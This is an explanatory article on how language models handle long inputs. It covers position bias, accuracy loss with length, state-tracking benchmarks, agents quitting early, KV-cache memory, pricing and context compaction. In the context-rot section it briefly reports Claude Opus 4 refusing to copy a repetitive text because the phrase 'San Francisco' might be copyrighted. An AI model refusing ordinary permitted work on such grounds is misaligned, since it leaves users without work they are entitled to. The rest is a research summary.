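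The last row of the table contains most of the answer. Each layer of a real transformer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. A token therefore keeps much of its own information. This helps the last tokens most, because they have no later tokens to pass their information on to. When both effects are present, the middle token comes out lowest.

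Keeping half at every layer would only delay the collapse, though. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the proportion vary from layer to layer. They proved that the first token takes over if the sum of the attention proportions grows without limit as layers are added, and that later tokens keep some influence if the sum stays finite. They then estimated the proportions in trained models and compared each position's predicted influence with its measured influence, in 30 combinations of model and text. The average mismatch was 0.09, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory (0 would be a perfect match). They don't claim that every transformer must have a U-shaped curve.

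Position encodings, which tell the model where each token is, also bias it toward the end of the input. ALiBi, one such encoding, subtracts an amount proportional to distance from every attention score. If the penalty is 0.01 per token, the score of a token 100 places back drops by one, and softmax gives that token 37% of the weight of an equally good match right beside the current token. The more common rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the score depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues found that both methods favour nearby tokens within a layer, while the causal mask favours the earliest tokens across layers. MPT uses ALiBi and LongChat uses a rotary encoding, and both models missed information in the middle.

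### What training adds

Training data can produce the same curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the models learned to begin with the first items. The other was to recall only the last few items, which taught them to favour the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks developed a U-shaped curve. Llama 3.2 1B still recalled almost everything, but now started from either end of the list. Predicting ordinary text probably requires similar recall, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences and sometimes on something much earlier.

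The preference for early items also depended on the causal mask. T5, whose encoder reads its input in both directions, learned the whole-list task without developing that preference. Liu and colleagues had earlier tested Flan-UL2, another model with a two-way encoder, and found that its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions on inputs no longer than those it was trained on. On longer inputs, its accuracy also dipped in the middle.

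Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted attention sinks, which are tokens at the very start of an input that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content. This eliminated the preference for early items and worsened recall of the whole list, but did not change recall of the last few items.

All of this explains which parts of the input get a model's attention and influence its output by default, but the link between these patterns and wrong answers is less certain than it looks. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased small models' attention to punctuation and short grammatical words by 16–24%, because they suspected that these tokens help models retain context. On balance, the models did no better. How fast attention fell with distance also did not predict which models could retrieve a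 fact. The largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters, so these results are more a reason for caution about inferring errors from attention than evidence about large systems.

### Is the effect inevitable?

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the U shape is there before any training. An untrained model has random weights, so no key matches a query better than any other, and attention splits evenly, just as in the toy network. For a long input and H attention layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 for the start, 1 for the end) on the final vector is

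influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With two layers, this gives 4.6 for a token 1% of the way into the input, 0.69 for one halfway through and 0 for one at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at the last token, so the weak region is in the middle.

To check this, Chowdhury measured how strongly the final vector of an untrained Qwen2 model (24 layers, 2,048 tokens of input) responds to a small change in each input token. The ranking of positions matched the theory with a correlation of 0.99, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. Ordinary training increased the ratio between the influence of the strongest and weakest positions from about 100 to about 1,000.

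Chowdhury concludes that the effect is "a structural inevitability" of deep models of this type, but also says that it may be possible to overcome the bias and that the measured influence does not directly measure retrieval accuracy. "Inevitability" is a fair description of the model before training, when attention is even, but it is too strong for the accuracy of a trained model, whose attention is uneven. An attention head that has learned to look for the refund period can put most of its weight on one token in the middle of the input, and the average curve is a poor guide to that token's influence.

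*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can reduce this weakness. The study followed Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, through further training on 200 billion tokens, intended to double its window to 64,000 tokens. Three quarters of this text consisted of documents longer than 32,000 tokens. The study used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. Before the extra training, perplexity on the answer was especially high when the sentence lay between 30% and 80% of the way through a long input. It fell substantially during training. Most of the heads that copy words from the input already existed, and the extra training strengthened them.

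This result is also limited because it concerns one model and uses perplexity, which measures how strongly the model expected the right answer, not how often it gave it. On the usual pass-or-fail version of the test, the model scored 100% after 50 billion tokens, but its perplexity kept improving until about 150 billion. A model can therefore score perfectly on an easy test and still have room to get better at finding information in the input.

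### Where the effect persists in 2026

Some tests found little sign of this effect. *Counting-Stars* (2024), a test in which models collect several scattered facts from a long text, could not strongly confirm the effect and suggested that it occurs only for certain tasks, lengths and models. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for embedding search, hid a single relevant sentence at 11 different positions in a long text and found no notable variation in accuracy. Chroma's task was simple, since models had to find only one sentence and little of the surrounding text could be mistaken for the answer.

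Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage test on newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, with 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, against 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo three years earlier. The two newer gaps are so small that they may be partly chance. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, still had a gap of 6.8 points. Gaps were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Most models' curves kept a shallow U shape.

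The comparison with 2023 slightly overstates the new models' improvement, because Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random passages instead of search results that lacked the answer. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also had trouble with random passages, so most of the improvement is surely real.

It doesn't extend to every task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of an input of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and varied the text around it. With neutral prose, most of the models they tried in this way did equally well at both places. When the surrounding text consisted of other mathematics problems without solutions, four open-weight models of 2026 lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle:

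- DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- MiMo-V2.5-Pro
- Kimi-K2.6
- GLM-5.1

When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, three of these four models stayed within 6 points even at 64,000 tokens, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32 points. An older model from the same company, MiMo-v2-Flash, had dropped from 96% at the end to 8% in the middle.

Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the input matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. The models often solved the wrong problem, so their errors apparently involve more than a failure to see the right one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be interference from similar questions more than an effect of position. They also had only 50 problems per condition, so any single figure is uncertain by up to 14 percentage points either way.

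Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Among the models they do cover, large ones now show only a small position effect when they have to find one clearly relevant passage. The effect is still sizeable in small models, and in larger ones when the input is full of text that looks like the task itself. Most RAG systems resemble the easier case. A handbook chatbot, for example, reads ten chunks followed by the question, and only a few of those chunks could be mistaken for the answer.

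The effect may be even weaker with real search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites 2025 work that found it marginal in practical RAG. A search puts misleading passages as well as useful ones at the start and end of the list, so a model's preference for those positions helps both about equally.

### Reordering, repeating and retraining

The easiest remedy is to put the best passage first or last. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by up to 22 points, and it can raise GPT-5.2's by about two. But it requires knowing which passage is best, and a firm whose reranker can identify it could often just delete the weaker passages, as Liu and colleagues also suggested.

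Without a reranker, the model's own attention can be used to order the documents. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (Baker, Raut and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that sorts them by how much attention each receives, after correcting for the attention its position would attract anyway. As its title indicates, *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) finds that this correction is not enough when the sorting is done in a single pass.

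Reordering gets harder when an answer needs several passages. There are 190 ways to place two passages in 20 positions, and 4,845 ways to place four. Baker and colleagues tested three older models on such questions and found that accuracy also depended on the distance between the needed passages, with higher accuracy when they were next to each other. A refund rule in one chunk and its exception for sale items in another should therefore go side by side. A system can do this by keeping chunks from the same document together.

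Putting the question both before and after the documents lets the model read every document with the question already in its context. If the question comes only at the end, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the documents' keys and values. In the key-value test, repeating the question raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. It barely helped in the 20-passage test, perhaps because finding an exact match is much easier than telling the right passage from 19 similar ones that lack the answer.

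When a task sits in the middle of the input, repeating it at the end helps more than repeating it in the middle. Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested nine models at 8,000 tokens, and a second copy at the end brought all of them to within 4 points of their accuracy when the task was at the end. A second copy in the middle helped some models and did nothing for others. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully closed the gap for only two of the four older models that needed it, and left the other two 10 and 12 points short. A user's question usually comes last already, but repetition is useful for instructions that an agent received many thousands of tokens earlier.

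Letting the model reason before it answers also makes accuracy more even across positions, as Li and colleagues found with DeepSeek's models. They examined 65 questions on which the reasoning mode did better, and in 38% of them the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents. Reasoning uses more tokens and makes the answer slower.

Shortening the documents works less well. When Baker and colleagues replaced each document with a summary, accuracy varied less with position, but the two assistant models became less accurate overall, probably because the summaries left out facts needed to answer the questions.

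Training on long documents comes closest to addressing the cause, and users of a rented model benefit without doing anything. But it takes the developer a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues estimate that their run took 4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and it covered inputs only up to 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million-token windows now on sale.

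## How accuracy changes as the input gets longer

The length effect, also called context rot, is the loss of accuracy from adding text, wherever the needed passage is. It already appeared in the 20-passage test of 2023, where models did worse when the right passage came first among the 20 than when they were given only that passage. Tests of the length effect add text and change nothing else, unlike tests of the position effect, which move the passage within one input.

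The firm could fit far more than ten chunks of its handbook into a million-token window, but one reason not to is that accuracy tends to fall as the input gets longer.

### Why more text makes a lookup harder

Softmax gives a simple reason to expect a length effect. Suppose the newest token's query scores 8 against the key of the token with the answer, and 0 against each of N irrelevant tokens. The answer's share of the mixture is then

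share = e^8 / (e^8 + N)

Since e^8 is about 2,981, the share is 0.75 when N is 1,000 and 0.003 when N is 1,000,000. The last column shows the same calculation for a head that scores the answer 15 instead of 8:

| Irrelevant tokens | Answer's share, score 8 | Answer's share, score 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99.97% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 77% |

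If a model had only the first kind of lookup, a million-token window would be nearly useless. Real models do much better, mainly because the score goes through an exponential. When the text gets a thousand times longer, the right token's score has to rise by only ln(1,000), about 6.9, to keep the same share of attention. Training can produce heads that do this by enlarging the weights that make the queries and keys, which widens the gap between the scores of good and bad matches. Llama 3 70B has 5,120 heads, and a few of them are enough to find the right token and pass its content to later layers.

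A tiny share of the attention weight can be enough for the answer to stand out. If the irrelevant value vectors are equally long and point in random directions, they mostly cancel each other. At a million tokens, the contribution of an answer with just 0.3% of the weight would then be about three times as strong as the sum of the irrelevant ones. Real text isn't random, so the cancellation is less complete.

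The toy case underestimates the effect of distractors because it gives every token except the answer a score of 0. Suppose the head scores the answer 15 and each of four distractors 14. The answer's share is then at most 1 / (1 + 4/e), or about 40%, however short the text is, and raising all five scores equally doesn't change that limit. To raise it, the head must widen the gap between the answer's score and the distractors', which requires telling the refund period for customers from the one for suppliers. A longer extract from the handbook is likely to contain more of these near matches, so in real documents the effect of length comes partly from the distractors in the added text.

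### Chroma's experiments of 2025

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber kept each question and its answer fixed and changed only the text around them, to measure the effect of length alone. They worked for Chroma, whose database business benefits if customers fetch a few passages instead of pasting in everything, but they published their code so others can repeat the tests.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. The researchers hid a sentence containing the answer, the "needle", in a "haystack" of either essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers. They tested each combination of needle and haystack at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, for a total of 194,480 model calls. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

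One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" For each question, the team wrote eight needles that answered it, some in nearly the same words and others in quite different ones. They measured each needle's similarity to its question with five embedding models and averaged the results. The averages for the essay needles ran from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 would mean that the two vectors pointed the same way. In short inputs, the better language models found even the least similar needles, so the needles themselves weren't too hard. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. For example, an employee might ask about "sending back" an item when the handbook mentions only a "refund window." That mismatch can make a search miss the page, and it also makes a model less reliable at finding the page in a long input.

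Next, Hong and colleagues added distractors alongside a needle that was easy to find. The correct answer, the best writing advice the narrator got from a classmate, was to write every week. One distractor gave a tip from a professor, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave advice the narrator no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and these differences grew as the input got longer.

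Model families also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one. Both count equally as errors in a plain accuracy score, even though a missing answer from the refund chatbot is an inconvenience and a wrong one gives a customer the wrong deadline.

All 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order. This is surprising, because a stray sentence about writing advice ought to stand out more in a coherent essay than in a jumble. Hong and colleagues suggest that the structure of a text may affect how attention works over long inputs, but they did not test why. They also tested whether needles are harder to find among text on the same topic. The results were inconclusive, since the topic mattered in the essays but hardly at all in the research papers.

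A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about long chat histories from a benchmark called LongMemEval. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every family of models did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when given the full history. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history didn't give the dates. Letting models reason before answering improved both scores but didn't close the gap.

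In the simplest task, models had to copy a text in which one word was repeated up to 10,000 times, with a single different word among the copies. All of them got worse as the text got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce words that weren't in the input, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes refused on the grounds that the repetition of "San Francisco" might be copyrighted. Because the output grew along with the input, the failures may come from writing a long text as much as from reading one.

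These experiments are good evidence that input length alone hurt the models of mid-2025, even on easy questions. Newer models have since replaced the 18 tested, and models have improved quickly at this kind of needle question.

### From one needle to many

The original needle test, from 2023, was even easier because the question and the needle shared most of their words. By 2025 leading models scored nearly perfectly on it, so researchers developed harder tests.

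NoLiMa (2025) removes the shared words. In one example, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, so the test combines context memory with weight-based memory. Hong and colleagues cite it as evidence that accuracy drops greatly with length, but note that 72.4% of its question pairs need outside knowledge. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model doesn't know where the museum is. They also cite AbsenceBench, which tests whether a model notices missing text, as another case where accuracy falls with length. Attention is poorly suited to that task because a missing passage has no key for a query to match.

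RULER (2024) has 13 tasks of four types: retrieving facts, following a chain of links through the text, aggregating many items, and answering questions. Stanford University's public ranking of long-context models, started in September 2025, included two of these tasks. Mai and Attia (2025) noted in *HELM Long Context* that models still had room to improve on many of the ranking's tests.

A year later, models had much less room to improve. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on parts of RULER and of HELMET, a similar collection. At 512,000 tokens, five models available through company APIs scored near the maximum: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The best open-weight models scored above 90% at 128,000 tokens. Finding a fact that the text states outright is now nearly solved, at least up to half a million tokens. A chatbot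 with the refund page somewhere in a long input, and no similar pages around it, should usually answer correctly.

MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) is a test in which the wrong answers resemble the right one. A user might ask for several poems about rain during a long chat, then ask for the third one again. All the poems match the topic, so the model must also track their order. *Trace as State* (2026) describes the test's second version as matching a final request to the correct earlier exchange. Secondary reports put models' spring 2026 scores on this version at about 32% to 76% with inputs of 1 million tokens. By September, such reports gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 98.5% with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. Part of the difference may come from the shorter inputs, but the test is probably close to solved at those lengths.

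In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names. The model has to explore the network outward from a starting node, which means combining links from different parts of the input. According to figures from an Anthropic system card that Agentpedia reproduces, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. On an easier version, where the model only has to find the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at 1 million tokens.

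Hong and colleagues point out that the fall between the two lengths isn't due to length alone, because a longer input also means a bigger network to explore. The same problem affects more realistic tests. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) uses generated internal documents for four imaginary firms with between 12 and 10,000 employees, in collections that exceed 230,000 documents. Five models did progressively worse as the input approached the size of a real company's document collection. A larger company also has more people and projects for a model to confuse, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length, but a firm choosing a chatbot would care about the combined effect.

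### Tasks in which every update counts

In the tasks that are nearly solved, the answer is somewhere in the text, even if similar passages surround it. Yen and colleagues built *LEAPS* around two kinds of task where the text doesn't contain the answer. State tracking means working out how things stand after a long series of changes. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many earlier ones, such as a chess player's next move from the player's past games.

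The state-tracking tasks include following balls under cups as someone swaps the cups, counting piles of coins, keeping a stock exchange's list of open orders up to date, and working out what a file contains after a series of edits. A patient person could do all of them perfectly, because each step is simple and the state to remember stays small. But one missed step can make every later state wrong. If a model handled each update correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete 1,000 updates without a mistake 37% of the time and 5,000 updates less than 1% of the time.

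The results were far worse than those on retrieval. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better on the cups, coins and orders tasks than a naive strategy that mostly ignores the input. Some models' scores across the tasks fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. In pattern learning, accuracy sometimes rose at moderate lengths and then fell, though it should have kept rising because the extra examples carry information.

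Reasoning at length didn't stop the models from failing. One version of Qwen 3.5 wrote out the cup swaps one at a time and reached its token limit at the 817th. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, looked at two examples from a set of market data, inferred that the answer was always the last number in the row, and ignored the rest. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens helped on some tasks, but doubling it again brought little further improvement.

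Two choices in this test make the models look weaker than they might be in use. Yen and colleagues told them not to solve state tracking by writing code, although an agent with a code interpreter could follow the cups exactly. They wanted to test what a model can do unaided, since many real situations are too messy to turn into a program. They also used medium reasoning effort and only 50 questions per dataset for the API models. With so few questions, small differences between those models mean little.

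A second benchmark shows more precisely which kinds of change cause the trouble. Ai2's *StateBench* (2026), released in November by a non-profit research institute, illustrates the general problem with a mystery novel. If John gives Mary the knife just before the murder, the reader needs to know who has it now. The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), sorts changes into four levels of difficulty. They are easiest to see as amendments to the handbook:

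| Kind of change | Example in the handbook | What the model needs | Leading models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | "The refund period is 45 days" | The one statement | Strong |
| Overwritten | "The refund period is now 45 days" | The latest statement | Strong |
| Changed relative to itself | "Extend the refund period by 5 days" | Every change since the last fixed value | No better than chance on long inputs |
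| Exchanged with another | "Swap the periods for coats and shoes" | Every change that could have affected either item | No better than chance on long inputs |

The researchers generated sequences of 8 to 64,000 such changes. They started with a sequence of the hardest kind and rewrote its changes to produce the three easier versions. All four versions therefore have the same number of variables and changes in the same places, and differ only in the kind of change.

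Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of their context windows. The models were at most a few months old, so the weakness is current. This is a reason for the firm to keep the current refund period written out in full on its page, so that a model never has to reconstruct it from a log of amendments.

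Part of the difficulty seems to come from the transformer architecture itself. Among small models trained from scratch on sequences of up to 256 changes, transformers learned the first two levels, but even the best became unreliable beyond about ten times the training length. They didn't fully learn the hardest level even at training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size state as it reads, learned the first three levels and stayed perfectly accurate up to 64,000 changes.

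Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage shrank in models pretrained on ordinary text. A 7-billion-parameter model that combined both designs reached only about 90% on the second level and did no better than chance on the hardest. Wording also affected accuracy, with small pretrained models scoring almost perfectly on the easiest level when the problem resembled a RULER task but close to chance when the same problem was written as changes to spreadsheet cells. A model can therefore score well on a familiar benchmark and fail the same task in another form.

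Such problems also come up outside benchmarks. In short Python programs from a test of code understanding, the number of steps where a different value could change the final result varied. Some programs depended on only a few steps, like the easy levels, and others on nearly all of them, like the hard ones. A coding agent that has to predict what a program does will meet both kinds.

### Agents that give up before the window is full

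Most of these tests consist of one long text and one question. But an agent's input grows as it works, and much of the added text records its own failed attempts. *LOCA-bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents in such a growing context because, according to its abstract, most earlier benchmarks covered only single-step retrieval.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested four open-weight models on web research questions that can take dozens of searches to answer. GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0 and MiniMax-M2.5 had context windows of about 200,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-397B had one of 256,000. A separate model sorted every run by how it ended: giving up, answering while admitting doubts, answering confidently, or running out of context window space or turns. It agreed with human experts on 98.7% of 300 runs.

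The models mostly stopped too soon. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Qwen3.5 answered 35% correctly and gave up or offered a wrong answer it was unsure of in another 53.4% of its runs. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 33.8% and 58.2%. Neither model ever ran out of context space or reached the limit of 100 rounds, and they averaged about 22 and 28 tool calls, respectively. Wrong answers were more often confident in short runs, but giving up or guessing became the more common failures as the context grew.

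Long runs are also the ones with hard questions, so that pattern doesn't prove that length is to blame. To check, Xia and colleagues ran every question five times. Models occasionally failed questions they usually got right, and many of those failures also ended in giving up or guessing. They then had a model mark which steps of GLM-4.7's runs on another benchmark showed struggle, meaning repeated failure or no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more struggle ended in giving up or guessing more often, and so did longer runs among those with similar amounts of struggle. Length and a record of failure both seem to matter, although an unusually hard question can produce both.

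Xia and colleagues found that prompting a model to continue, up to twice per run, barely reduced the share of BrowseComp runs that ended in giving up or guessing. The share fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5. The old attempts were still in the context and apparently led the model to give up or guess again. Methods that removed or condensed those attempts worked much better.

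The study left out the strongest commercial models because it needed to analyze the models' reasoning, which those providers usually encrypt. Those models may keep working longer. The result still matters for interpreting context-window figures, because the agents it tested stopped with most of their turns unused and room left in the window.

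## What a long context costs, and how systems keep it short

Even when a model reads a long input accurately, the KV cache takes up memory for as long as the model works on that input. Its size is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

In Llama 3 70B, the 64 heads in each of the 80 layers share 8 sets of keys and values. Each key or value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes each. A token has both a key and a value in every set, so it takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB, although its text is only a few letters long.

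The refund chatbot's ten chunks, 5,000 tokens in all, take up 1.6 GB of memory. A million tokens would take 328 GB. The H100, a chip (GPU) widely used to run language models, has 80 GB, so one user's million tokens would need more than four of them, before counting the model's weights.

### How the cache got smaller

Newer models need a much smaller cache. In September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model whose cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 MB for a million tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Llama 3 70B needs 368 times as much, although it has about an eighth as many weights.

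*How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), a company blog post from three.dev, explains the decline by calculating the cache per token as the product of four numbers, all of which designers have reduced: the entries stored per token in each layer, the layers that store entries, the values in each entry, and the bytes per value.

| Model | What its designers did | Cache for a million tokens |
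|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (2023) | Every head keeps its own keys and values | 2.6 TB |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Eight heads share one key and one value | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | All heads in a layer share one short vector | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | One entry covers several tokens, with 1 byte per number | 3.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | Layers share entries, with about half a byte per number | 0.89 GB |

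Standard software used to store a table of attention scores for every pair of tokens, which took more memory than the cache. For Llama 1 65B and a million tokens, the table would have taken another 128 TB. FlashAttention computes the scores piece by piece, without storing the full table.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, and only some of them build entries for the whole context. The others reuse an earlier layer's entries but compute their own queries, so they can retrieve different information from the same entries. Each entry has 512 numbers, which DeepSeek stores in 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers. An entry therefore takes 288 bytes, and 890 bytes holds about three. DeepSeek also rounded the numbers this way late in training so that the model would adapt to the lost precision. Llama 3 70B keeps 80 entries per token, each with 2,048 numbers.

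DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed to read the cache. In Llama 3 70B, a query scores every earlier token. In DeepSeek's model, a light index scores the entries, and attention uses only the highest-scoring ones (512 of them in the upper half of the network) along with a window of the most recent tokens. The 890 bytes exclude that window's separate cache, which stays the same size however long the input is. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million adds only about a quarter to the arithmetic for writing one token. Selecting 512 entries is plenty for finding a refund period but may be too few for a task in which thousands of earlier changes all matter.

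### What each new token costs

A server answers many users at once and keeps their caches on the same chips. Longer contexts make each cache larger, so the server can handle fewer users at a time and has to read more cache for each token it writes.

In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) measured how context length affects cost. They ran three open-weight models on servers with 8 or 16 H100s, which Nvidia makes. They sent requests of random lengths up to a set maximum, had the model write 1,024 tokens for each, and recorded the most tokens per second that the server could produce. A server's hourly rent doesn't change with request length, so fewer tokens per second means a higher cost per token. Raising the maximum from 16,000 tokens to 256,000 multiplied the cost per written token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6 and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder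 Next. On a small desktop machine that handled one request at a time, several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts.

These ratios cover only writing the output, not the work of reading a long text for the first time, because the server had already stored the cache of the input. They also apply only to these three models, and a model with a cache as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's should show a smaller gap.

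### Prompt caching and prices

A program that uses a rented model sends the whole input again with every request. With prompt caching, the provider saves the KV cache and reuses it when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. The match has to start at the first token because each token's key and value depend on everything before it. If one word changes near the beginning, the provider must recompute everything from that word on. A firm should therefore put its fixed instructions and documents first and the employee's question last.

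OpenAI's September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, costs $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 per million tokens written to the cache and $1 per million read from it. If an input exceeds 272,000 tokens, all three prices double for the entire request and the output price rises from $50 to $75 per million. Anthropic also charges $10 for input to Claude Fable 5.1, but only $0.25 for cache reads. Its cache writes cost $12.50 for five minutes of storage or $20 for an hour. It adds no surcharge for length, though in October 2025 it still charged extra above 200,000 input tokens. All prices are from September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models.

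If the firm pasted 900,000 tokens of its handbook into the input, less than a fifth of the whole, one question would cost this much before the model wrote anything:

| Input for one question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 retrieved tokens, no caching | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| 900,000 tokens, no caching | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| 900,000 tokens, written to the cache | $22.50 | $11.25 |
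| 900,000 tokens, read from the cache | $1.80 | $0.23 |

Caching saves money from the second question on, provided that question arrives before the cache expires. Even with caching, the long input costs 36 times as much as the retrieved chunks with Astra and 4.5 times as much with Fable.

Agents cost more because they reread their history at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context after 100 steps is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or 10.1 million tokens. At Astra's prices, that costs $101 without caching and about $12 with it. Real agents process similar amounts. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on one set of programming tasks.

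### Compaction

The most common way to stop a history from growing is compaction:

1. The program adds every message, tool call and result to the input.
2. When the input passes a threshold, the program asks the model to summarize it.
3. The program starts a fresh input that contains the original task and the summary, and leaves out everything else.
4. The agent carries on until the input passes the threshold again. The next summary then condenses the previous summary along with the newer messages.

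Products often wait until the window is nearly full to compact the context. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) lists a threshold of 80% of the window for GitHub's Copilot CLI and 90% for another tool. By then, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, old and mistaken text has been affecting the agent's work for many steps. Compacting at fixed intervals can come too early, interrupting the agent halfway through a subtask and erasing information it was about to use.

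The contents of the summary matter a lot. Belcak and colleagues found that the summaries that preserved accuracy best resembled a briefing for a colleague taking over a shift. They contained the task in nearly its original wording, along with the current activity, next steps, plan, completion criteria and pointers to relevant files. Even-handed accounts of the history worked poorly because models gave too much space to whatever had come up often.

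Belcak and colleagues then tested compaction on six sets of long tasks with two commercial models, at limits far below the models' windows. The table gives the percentage solved on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) and FRAMES (824 questions that require several Wikipedia articles), together with an open-weight model that coped badly:

| Test and model | Full history | 48,000-token limit | 32,000 | 16,000 |
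|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0 | 49.2 | 40.4 | 3.6 |
| FRAMES, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 87.1 |

For the two commercial models, compaction usually matched the full history. Across all six sets, neither lost more than 2 points in more than 5 of its 22 configurations. The looser limits are weak evidence on SWE-bench because the typical run never reached them. With a 48,000-token limit, the median number of compactions was zero, so gains of 3 or 4 points there are probably largely due to chance. The 16,000-token limit is more informative, and there one model lost 1.2 points and the other gained 0.2. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell sharply at that limit, mostly because the model wrote so much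 that it had little room for progress between summaries.

They also tested an extreme version, in which the model rewrote its summary after every action and discarded everything else. The context typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of SWE-bench, as good as its score with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, 2 points below its full-history score.

### Does a shorter context lower the bill?

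Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction cuts costs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, assuming that providers would charge a fifth of the normal price for a 16,000-token context, in line with the Nvidia measurements. At list prices, running SWE-bench with the 16,000-token limit cost 26% less for Claude Opus 4.5 but 21% more for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reread 54 million fewer tokens from the cache, which saved $22, but it wrote 2.2 million more tokens, which cost $44, and took in more uncached input.

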